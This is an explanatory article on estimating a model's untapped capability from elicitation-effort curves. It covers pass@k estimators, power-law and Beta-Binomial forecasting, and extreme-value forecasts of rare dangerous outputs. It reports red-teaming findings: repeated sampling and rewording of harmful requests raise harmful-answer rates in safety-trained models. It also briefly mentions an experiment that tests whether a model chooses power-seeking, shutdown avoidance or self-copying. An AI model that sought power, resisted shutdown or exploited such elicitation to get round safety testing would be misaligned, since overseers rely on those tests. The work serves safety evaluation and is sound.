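# Estimating a Model's Untapped Capability from Elicitation-Effort Curves

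## What an elicitation-effort curve shows

An elicitation-effort curve shows how well an AI model performs on a set of tasks as testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. They can use repeated attempts, longer runs, extra training, better instructions or skilled human work. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups measure these curves mainly in safety testing, where they need to know whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Every test stops at some level of effort, and other people may later go beyond it. Evaluators therefore try to extend the curve past its last measured point to estimate how much capability their test left untapped. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these estimates.

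### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a necessary tool or ended the run too soon. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and notes that a failed performance does not imply a lack of competence.

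*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. Its example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then built different software around the same model, which exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. The first score therefore mostly reflected how the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the testing method is really a claim about a testing configuration.

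The lower bound applies only to the tasks in the test, and Barnett and Thiergart caution that real-world tasks do not come from standardised test sets. The bound can also be too high. The evaluation group METR advises testers to correct failures that look easy to fix, but warns that they may overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious.

### Elicitation and the units of effort

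Elicitation is everything testers do to a finished model to get its best performance on a task. The techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several responses. Many of them rely on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the agents that METR (2024) built on GPT-4, for example, the scaffold let the model repeatedly choose between running a command and taking a step of reasoning. METR gave each agent a token budget, or limit for one run, of 500,000 tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

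An effort curve needs a stated unit on its horizontal axis, and testers have at least five to choose from:

- Attempts: the tester runs the same task repeatedly from the start. AISI calls this parallel use of a budget.
- Run length, in tokens: the model gets one long run, in which it can explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. This is serial use.
- Fine-tuning, in training steps or examples: the tester trains the finished model further, on demonstrations or with rewards.
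- Prompt search, in the number of prompts tried.
- Labour, in hours of skilled work: people read the failed runs and repair the prompt, the tools or the scaffold. METR designed its elicitation guidelines so that a small, experienced team could hopefully follow them within a month.

Headroom is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with more or better elicitation. A curve can saturate, or flatten along one axis, while headroom remains. In METR's study, the agents' success rate had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, yet METR wrote, "We expect substantial headroom to remain." It had not tried several obvious techniques, and it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service. The test setup can also cause a flat stretch. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists turn limits, timeouts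 and poor handling of a model's limited working memory among the possible causes.

McFadyen and colleagues also define the curve for run length exactly. For each run, they record the total number of tokens at which the model first reached its final credited score. The curve's height at budget t is the average score over all runs, counting each run as zero until it reaches its final credited score. One batch of long runs therefore yields the score at every smaller budget. METR derived its curve in a similar way in 2024, which was possible because it had not told its agents their budget. The left part of such a curve shows the scores of truncated long runs, and an agent that knew it had only a tenth of the tokens might have worked differently.

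### Why evaluators want the unmeasured part

Work on drawing out a model's abilities continues after its developer has fixed the safety measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* notes that improvements made after training use relatively little computation, so many more actors can make them than can afford to train a large model. It recommends that safety policies include a "safety buffer" for such gains. METR's example protocol also adds a safety margin, because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, or malicious outsiders may do so, particularly if they have stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

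The size of the margin matters most near a capability threshold, the level at which a developer has promised to act. Suppose a company will add security measures once a model solves 50% of a set of attack tasks, and the model solves 40% at the largest budget tested. If the curve has gone flat, the model stays below the threshold. If the model still gains ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, an attacker with ten times the tester's budget will reach the threshold.

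How far to extend the curve depends on who might use the model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. McFadyen and colleagues consider both ends of the curve informative about risk, the high end for well-resourced actors and the low end for everyone else. The relevant budget also changes, since a run that is too expensive today becomes affordable as the cost per token falls.

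Evaluators could in principle measure the whole curve, but the most informative runs are often the most expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores on many benchmarks keep rising with the token budget. It lists as an open question whether cheaper runs can predict high-budget performance, and AISI is developing methods for this.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

For repeated attempts, the usual measures are pass@1, the expected share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k, the expected share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a given task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a (1 − p)^k chance of failing all k attempts and a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once. Pass@k is the average of this chance of success over all tasks.

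Take a test with just two tasks, which the model solves with chances of 50% and 1% per attempt.

| Attempts (k) | Task with a 50% chance | Task with a 1% chance | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% |

After five attempts, further attempts at the easier task add little to pass@k. Between 10 and 100 attempts, pass@k rises by 27 percentage points, almost entirely because of the harder task. On a real benchmark, the tasks with a very small chance of success per attempt form the hard-task tail, which determines how pass@k changes once k is large. Using only the average success chance hides this tail. A tester who assumed 25.5% for both tasks would overestimate pass@10, predicting about 95%. The tail is also hard to measure with a small test. If the model makes ten attempts at the harder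 task, there is about a 90% chance that all of them fail and the tester records a zero.

Testers never know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced its programming model Codex. Kulal and colleagues had already used pass@k in 2019, generating k programs per problem and counting a problem as solved if any of them worked. Chen and colleagues observed that this gives noisy results. They instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and compute for each task

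pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With one success in four attempts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The average over tasks is the score.

A simpler method is to substitute the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove that their own formula is unbiased, meaning right on average, and show that the simpler one gives answers that are too low. Some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The simpler formula is too low because it is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the pool with replacement, which can pick the same failure twice. For the 1% task above, a tester who makes 100 attempts and uses the simpler formula will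 on average report a pass@100 of about 47%, but the true value is 63%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for using the estimator. The attempts must be independent, and n, the number of attempts made, must be reasonably large relative to k. When k equals n, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1. When k is greater than n, the estimate is undefined, because no group of k attempts exists and the formula divides by zero. The estimator can therefore fill in the curve only up to n. Extending the curve beyond n requires a further assumption about the tasks' chances of success, including those of tasks the model has never solved.

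Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. Their test, HumanEval, had 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic checks. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 70.2% according to the abstract and 72.3% according to the results table. These figures are old, but the spread of difficulty behind them is typical. For example, three problems printed in the paper had success chances of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt.

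Two other results from the same paper affect how to read any pass@k curve. First, the best temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, can depend on k. For a smaller Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a curve measured at a single temperature will understate performance at one end or the other. Second, the score depends on the verifier, the method used to decide which of several answers is correct. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to pick the working program from 100 attempts, but 44.5% when they had to submit one program and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Pass@k assumes that the tests are available to pick the answer, and researchers dispute whether a success of this kind amounts to a capability.

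### Why effort goes on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, multiplying effort by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 10 to 100 attempts is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. Testers use this axis partly because their budgets span several powers of ten, and partly because each extra unit of effort tends to add less than the one before. In the two-task example, the second attempt adds 13 percentage points, while attempts 11 through 100 add an average of 0.3 points each. On an ordinary axis, the curve would rise steeply at the left edge and then appear to climb very slowly.

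The convention can mislead because a straight line on such a chart means that costs grow exponentially for constant gains, as Toby Ord, a philosopher, explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The line also cannot stay straight, since no score exceeds 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve is roughly S-shaped and typically looks straight between scores of about 20% and 80%.

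The curve's shape also depends on the vertical scale. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures performance in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because if someone splits 110 independent attempts into groups of 100 and 10, the best one is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. If the same attempts are scored as a success rate, the curve bends.

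The slope of a curve on a logarithmic effort axis is naturally measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in effort. McFadyen and colleagues compute the slope at the end of a test by dividing the gain over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A three-point gain over that doubling therefore corresponds to about ten points per tenfold increase. They describe growth below one point as weak.

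Each elicitation-effort curve describes a single model, so a newer model's higher score is not evidence of headroom in an older one. Ord's essay discusses a chart on which OpenAI's o3 scored far above the earlier o1 on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. The largest o3 runs used over 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest o1 runs, and OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark. The chart therefore combined a change of model with two kinds of extra elicitation, and readers could not separate their effects.

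### Four views on extending the curve

Some researchers hold that the curve follows a formula that testers can fit to low-effort measurements and then apply to much larger efforts. Others expect the curve to level off, and try to estimate its ceiling from the part they have measured. Sceptics object that the measured part does not determine the rest, because different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce nearly the same scores up to a given effort and very different ones beyond it. A last group would put more effort into testing instead of projecting. For human misuse under fixed conditions, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* judges this approach by whether the testers are more capable than the adversaries they stand in for.

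## The case that repeated attempts follow a predictable law

The case for extending an effort curve is strongest for repeated attempts. Researchers have measured pass@k up to 10,000 attempts per task and can derive its typical shape from elementary probability. They have also made forecasts from small samples and checked them against held-out attempts.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

If a model gives every possible text some chance of appearing, it will eventually produce a correct answer to any problem. The practical question is how many attempts this takes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this on five tests: two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). On each of the first four, two Llama 3 models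 made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 to 140 problems. SWE-bench Lite needs long exchanges between the model and its scaffold, so to limit costs the researchers ran only 250 attempts per problem, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Every attempt started afresh, with the same prompt and settings.

Pass@k rose smoothly on all five tests. The researchers then ran smaller and older models on MATH and CodeContests, and some of these models gained the most.

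| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |

The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests, where none of the eight models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models saw too little code in training.

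To describe the rising curves, they adapted a formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had used it to relate success on coding problems to the amount of training computation. With positive constants a and b, fitted separately for each model and test, it is

pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

The formula for pass@k is exp(−ak^(−b)), where a and b are positive. Brown and colleagues call this an exponentiated power law and write it as exp(ak^b), with both constants negative. At k = 1 the first form gives e^(−a), so a determines the single-attempt score. As k grows, k^(−b) shrinks towards zero, so the formula always approaches a ceiling of 100%, and b determines how quickly.

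A rough fit of the formula to two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250 attempts, gives a b of about 0.21. The fitted curve predicts 26.9% at five attempts, where Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. It predicts about 76% at 10,000 attempts, far beyond the range they tested.

They also found that models from the same family had similar curves. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curves for a given test had much the same S-shape and nearly overlapped once the researchers shifted them sideways to a common point. Raising pass@k from one given level to another therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by roughly the same factor for every model in the family. In the formula, the models share b and differ in a. An evaluator might measure the whole curve of a small, cheap model and use its shape to extend the curve of a larger model in the same family,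 although Brown and colleagues did not test such forecasts.

The formula fitted worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departed from it. Brown and colleagues describe their laws as less exact than those relating a model's performance to its training computation, and as "encouraging early evidence". Even the good fits do not establish that the formula can forecast, because the researchers fitted each curve to up to 40 points spread over the full range of attempts, including large k. The fits show that two numbers can summarise a curve, but an evaluator needs to know whether the first 100 attempts would have predicted the next 9,900.

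### How different tasks combine into a power law

The forecast is more credible if we have reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond the measured range. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues offered one in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

For a single task with success chance p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, not as a power law. At p = 10%, this chance is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100.

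The tasks in a test, however, have many different success chances p. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. As k grows, this share depends only on how p is distributed close to zero.

Suppose that near zero the density of tasks is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A small b means that many tasks have tiny chances of success. The share of tasks with a chance below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b). The full calculation gives the same result. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so the average failure rate at large k is approximately

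∫ e^(−pk)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The integral runs over p from zero upwards, and substituting x = pk solves it. Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with k, but the average failure rate falls only as a power of k, because increasingly hard tasks account for most of it as the easier ones are solved.

Brown and colleagues fitted the same law. When failures are rare, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, so their formula gives a failure rate of about a·k^(−b).

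The simplest case is a test whose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 everywhere, which corresponds to b = 1, and the average failure rate is exactly

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

with p running from 0 to 1. The table compares this with a test on which every task has a 50% chance, and with one whose density is proportional to p^(−1/2), so that b = 0.5 and more of the tasks are very hard.

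| Attempts (k) | Failure rate, every task at 50% | Failure rate, chances spread evenly (b = 1) | Failure rate, more very hard tasks (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 27.0% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The first two tests have the same pass@1 but different curves. An evaluator can also use the constant b to estimate how many attempts further progress will take. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b = 1, four times as many when b = 0.5, and 32 times as many when b = 0.2.

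The derivation also suggests why related models have similar curves. For hard tasks, the curve depends only on the product of p and k, so multiplying every small chance by ten has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. If a larger model in a family raises the chances on hard tasks by a roughly constant factor, its curve will have the same shape as the smaller model's but lie further to the left.

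### When the power law does not arise

The power law depends on a supply of harder and harder tasks. If every task has at least some minimum chance of being solved on each attempt, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest task. This happens on every finite test that the model can fully solve. In the earlier two-task example, the average failure rate after k attempts is almost exactly half of 0.99^k from the tenth attempt on. The failure rate on a larger and more varied test can follow a power law over a long middle stretch, but the pattern always breaks when only the last few tasks remain unsolved.

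Tasks that the model cannot solve at all have the opposite effect, because the failure rate then levels off at their share of the test. If the model has a 30% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, pass@k approaches 50%. A task may be unsolvable because of how the test was designed or graded. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the official answer to the remaining problem was wrong. They also limited formal proofs to 200 tokens, so the model could not have proved a theorem that needs a longer proof. This might have contributed to the poor fit on MiniF2F-MATH, although they did not investigate it.

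Errors in automatic checking can also change p. Of the 122 CodeContests problems for which Brown and colleagues had Python solutions known to be correct, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. On these problems, a correct program also had to produce the particular output the tests required, which made the problems look harder than they were. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could give different results for the same program, so a model making many attempts might eventually pass by luck. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times per solution and took the majority result. They found a similar curve when they left these 34 problems out.

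Finally, the derivation assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it does not cover methods in which the model reads the error messages from its last attempt or the tester rewrites the prompt after each failure.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) turned this explanation into a forecasting method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Several of them, including Kazdan and Schaeffer, also worked on the earlier paper. The method is for an evaluator who can make only a limited number of attempts in total and wants to predict pass@k for a k much larger than the number of attempts per task.

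Kazdan and colleagues object to the usual way of extrapolating pass@k, which is to estimate it at every k up to the number of attempts made, fit a line through these points on logarithmic axes and extend it. They argue that the points are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same attempts. For any task with both successes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others. The points also differ greatly in reliability. For a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is one percentage point for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 points for the estimate of pass@100. An ordinary regression gives both the same weight.

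Two further objections are that some tests may not follow a power law at all, and that those that do may follow it only at large k. For example, suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.03/k^0.25. At small k the first term is much larger, so the curve falls steeply. Past about 90 attempts the second term is larger, and the curve falls much more slowly. A power law drawn through the values at 1 and 10 attempts would predict a failure rate of 0.016% at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate would be 0.31%, 19 times as high.

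These objections also apply to Brown and colleagues' formula, but Kazdan and colleagues use a different regression for comparison. It models pass@k itself as a power of k, so its forecasts can exceed 100%, which is impossible under Brown and colleagues' formula. The regression's poor results therefore don't directly test that formula.

The new method estimates the distribution of success chances and then calculates the curve from it. It has four steps:

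1. Assume that the tasks' success chances follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The constant α controls how many tasks lie close to zero, so it plays the role of b in the power law. The constant β does the same for tasks close to 100%.
2. For each task, record the number of attempts n and the number of successes c. Under the assumed distribution, the probability of this result is C(n, c)·B(c + α, n − c + β)/B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution.
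3. Multiply these probabilities over all tasks to get the likelihood, and choose the values of α and β that make it as large as possible.
4. Calculate the forecast from the fitted values, as pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β).

When α and β are both 1, the chances are spread evenly and the last formula gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), as in the derivation above.

The likelihood handles tasks that the model has never solved better than a simple estimate, which would give them a success chance of zero. If chances were spread evenly between zero and one, the model would fail all ten attempts on one task in 11, on average, so a few unsolved tasks don't show that any task is impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues had instead sorted the tasks into bins by observed success rate and fitted a distribution to the bin counts. According to Kazdan and colleagues, this puts too many tasks close to zero and makes the forecasts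 too low. The earlier paper had used the bins only to estimate the slope of the curve at large k, and Kazdan and colleagues extended the binning method to forecasts so that they could compare it with the likelihood method.

Their other change is to give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This favors harder tasks because, at large k, it makes almost no difference whether the model has a 25% or a 75% chance of solving a task on each attempt, since it will almost certainly solve the task either way. A task that the model solves early gets no more attempts until every other task has as many successes. Unlike the regression, the Beta-Binomial likelihood can handle the resulting unequal numbers of attempts.

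Kazdan and colleagues support the rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator. For that estimator, the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to the square root of p·(1 − p)^(2k−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so the most informative tasks for a forecast of pass@1,000 are those with about a 0.05% chance of success per attempt. The researchers expect something similar to hold for their own method but have not proved it.

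### How accurate the forecasts were

In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues created 64 tasks with evenly spread chances of success and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 total attempts, an average of four per task. The table gives the typical error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Method | Same number of attempts per task | Extra attempts at hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
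| Beta-Binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5 points |

This test favoured the Beta-Binomial method, because an even spread is a Beta distribution, so the method's main assumption was exactly true.

The tests on real models are more informative. Kazdan and colleagues had records of 10,000 attempts per task on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where success means the model complied, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and compare it with the full record. They used samples of roughly 1 to 100 attempts per task to forecast pass@k for values of k from 10 to 1,000, with three to six models on each test.

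Their forecasts were the closest to the full record across models and tests. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods'. The regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which the researchers capped at 100% before scoring. The binned fit consistently underestimated success at large k. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement on real data came from the sampling rule, but in simulations the rule helped most when a test had many easy tasks and a few very hard ones.

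These results are good evidence that an evaluator can extend a curve by one or two powers of ten under fixed conditions. They are weaker evidence for the longer forecasts that AI companies need. Kazdan and colleagues estimate that those forecasts would have to reach several powers of ten further than their own. With 10,000 attempts per task, they could not measure chances of success below about 1 in 10,000, so they could not check any forecast that depends on tasks with lower chances.

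Even an unlimited number of attempts at the same tasks can lead to the wrong forecast if the true distribution is not a Beta distribution. A forecast for a k much larger than n, the number of attempts per task, also depends on the fitted shape holding for chances far below 1/n.

### What happens when the spread is too narrow

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, give an example of how far a forecast can miss when it understates the differences between tasks. They mainly tested whether models released since September 2024 had improved more on hard competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark than their results on easier ones would predict. As a check, they also asked how much the older models, almost all of which had ten recorded attempts at each problem, would gain from extra attempts.

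On the hard problems, the older models succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts. When Meng and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, the figure rose to only 7.0%. Their first simulation, which treated the attempts as independent, had given 19.6%.

Attempts in this simulation are independent, meaning that each model-problem pair has a fixed chance of success that earlier failures do not change. That chance can differ between pairs. If every pair had a 3.8% chance, ten attempts at each would solve about 32% of them. In the paper's other simulations, the chance comes from a formula that combines the model's estimated ability with the problem's difficulty, and the first version of this check probably used the same formula.

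The real results were much more uneven. Attempts by the same model at the same hard problem had a correlation of about 0.51, so a model that failed once was very likely to fail again. Meng and colleagues conclude that these failures are systematic rather than random. A Beta-Binomial version of their simulation that included the measured correlation reproduced the 7.0%.

The replacement, a Beta-Binomial model, still gives each combination a fixed chance of success and treats its attempts as independent given that chance. The correlation appears because the chances vary widely, even between combinations that the ability and difficulty estimates would treat as alike. The result therefore does not contradict the explanation of the power law, but it does count against inferring a model's chances from general ratings of ability and difficulty. An evaluator who relied on the first simulation would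 have expected nine further attempts to add 15.8 percentage points, but they added 3.2.

Measuring this spread requires repeating the same tasks. An evaluator who runs each task once can measure the average success chance but not how that chance varies between tasks, however many tasks the test contains. An average of 3.8% could come from a model that has a small chance on every task, or from one that always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest. With more attempts, the first model would eventually solve every task, while the second would solve no new ones.

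## Predicting rare dangerous outputs from small tests

Developers test a model's safety on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a widely used model receives billions of queries a day. A dangerous answer that never appears in the test may still appear after release. To predict such answers, researchers extend a curve whose horizontal axis counts new queries, rather than repeated attempts at the same tasks as in pass@k.

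### The elicitation probability of a query

The main method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. It starts from a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled response to the query shows the dangerous behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single response, which will probably be harmless if p is small.

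Models often have a small but non-zero probability of giving a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.

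Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one dangerous response when the model answers each of n queries once.

The largest probabilities matter most because p, the chance that a query produces a dangerous response, can vary by many powers of ten. One query with a p of 10% adds as many expected dangerous responses as 100,000 queries with a p of one in a million. But small probabilities can still add up. A million queries with a p of one in a million have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous response.

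### A straight line for the upper tail

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one in n queries meets or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability estimates Q(100), and the highest estimates Q(1,000). A developer who expects a million queries needs Q(1,000,000), which is beyond the measured range.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to extend the curve. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially. They apply it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then in the upper tail

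log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n reaches:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before b.) The score therefore rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries. Converted back into a probability, the line becomes Q(n) = exp(−C·n^(−c)), with positive constants C and c. This has the same form and the same 100% ceiling as the power law for average pass@k. An evaluator who extends the line far enough will always predict a query that produces the behaviour almost every time.

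They expect a Gumbel distribution because searching for the maximum over more queries resembles training a model for longer, and the logarithm of a model's training loss falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computation rises. They offer this analogy as an intuition and rely on the experiments to support it.

The forecasting method converts the test queries' probabilities into scores and keeps the ten highest. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and extends the line to a share of 1/n.

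This example uses invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.01% and the tenth-highest is 0.0001%, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. With natural logarithms, a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5.

| Queries (n) | Score ψ(n) | Q(n) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
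| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.21 | 45% | forecast |

The line predicts that among a billion queries, one would work almost half the time, although no query in the test came close to working reliably. The forecast is also sensitive to chance. If the highest probability had been 0.003% and the ten scores had again formed a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

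### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would reveal information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw the information out. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

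In a second experiment, the researchers tested for misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that give a model its role) and treated each of about 100,000 prompts as a query.

For comparison, a log-normal baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test and calculates the expected maximum from it. It therefore predicts extreme queries mostly from ordinary ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

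| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail fit was better throughout the table, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights that 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, but the share across all test sizes was 72%. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method therefore usually gives a fair estimate but is sometimes badly wrong.

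The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For dangerous information, the tail fit underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this tendency grew with the length of the forecast. The forecasts correctly identified the better model in 63% of settings, and in 79% of those where the true results differed by more than a factor of 100.

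Most of the results on dangerous information concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling responses. In practice, a model could reveal the same facts in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test. However, these forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and 100 responses per query are too few to reliably measure probabilities much below 1%.

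The longest forecasts covered about three powers of ten. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues reached 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six powers of ten. They expect the line to extend that far because the extra distance is modest on logarithmic axes, but testing this would have required millions or billions of queries.

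### When the assumptions fail

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. If users later ask in ways that work better, the upper tail shifts and the forecast will be too low, by an amount that can't be estimated from the test data. Even small changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. They then sampled 100 responses per request from Llama-3.1-8B on a subset of 100 requests. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when they used the rewording they had estimated to be riskiest for each request.

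Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, which would let developers build tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that a trial does not capture changes over time and suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

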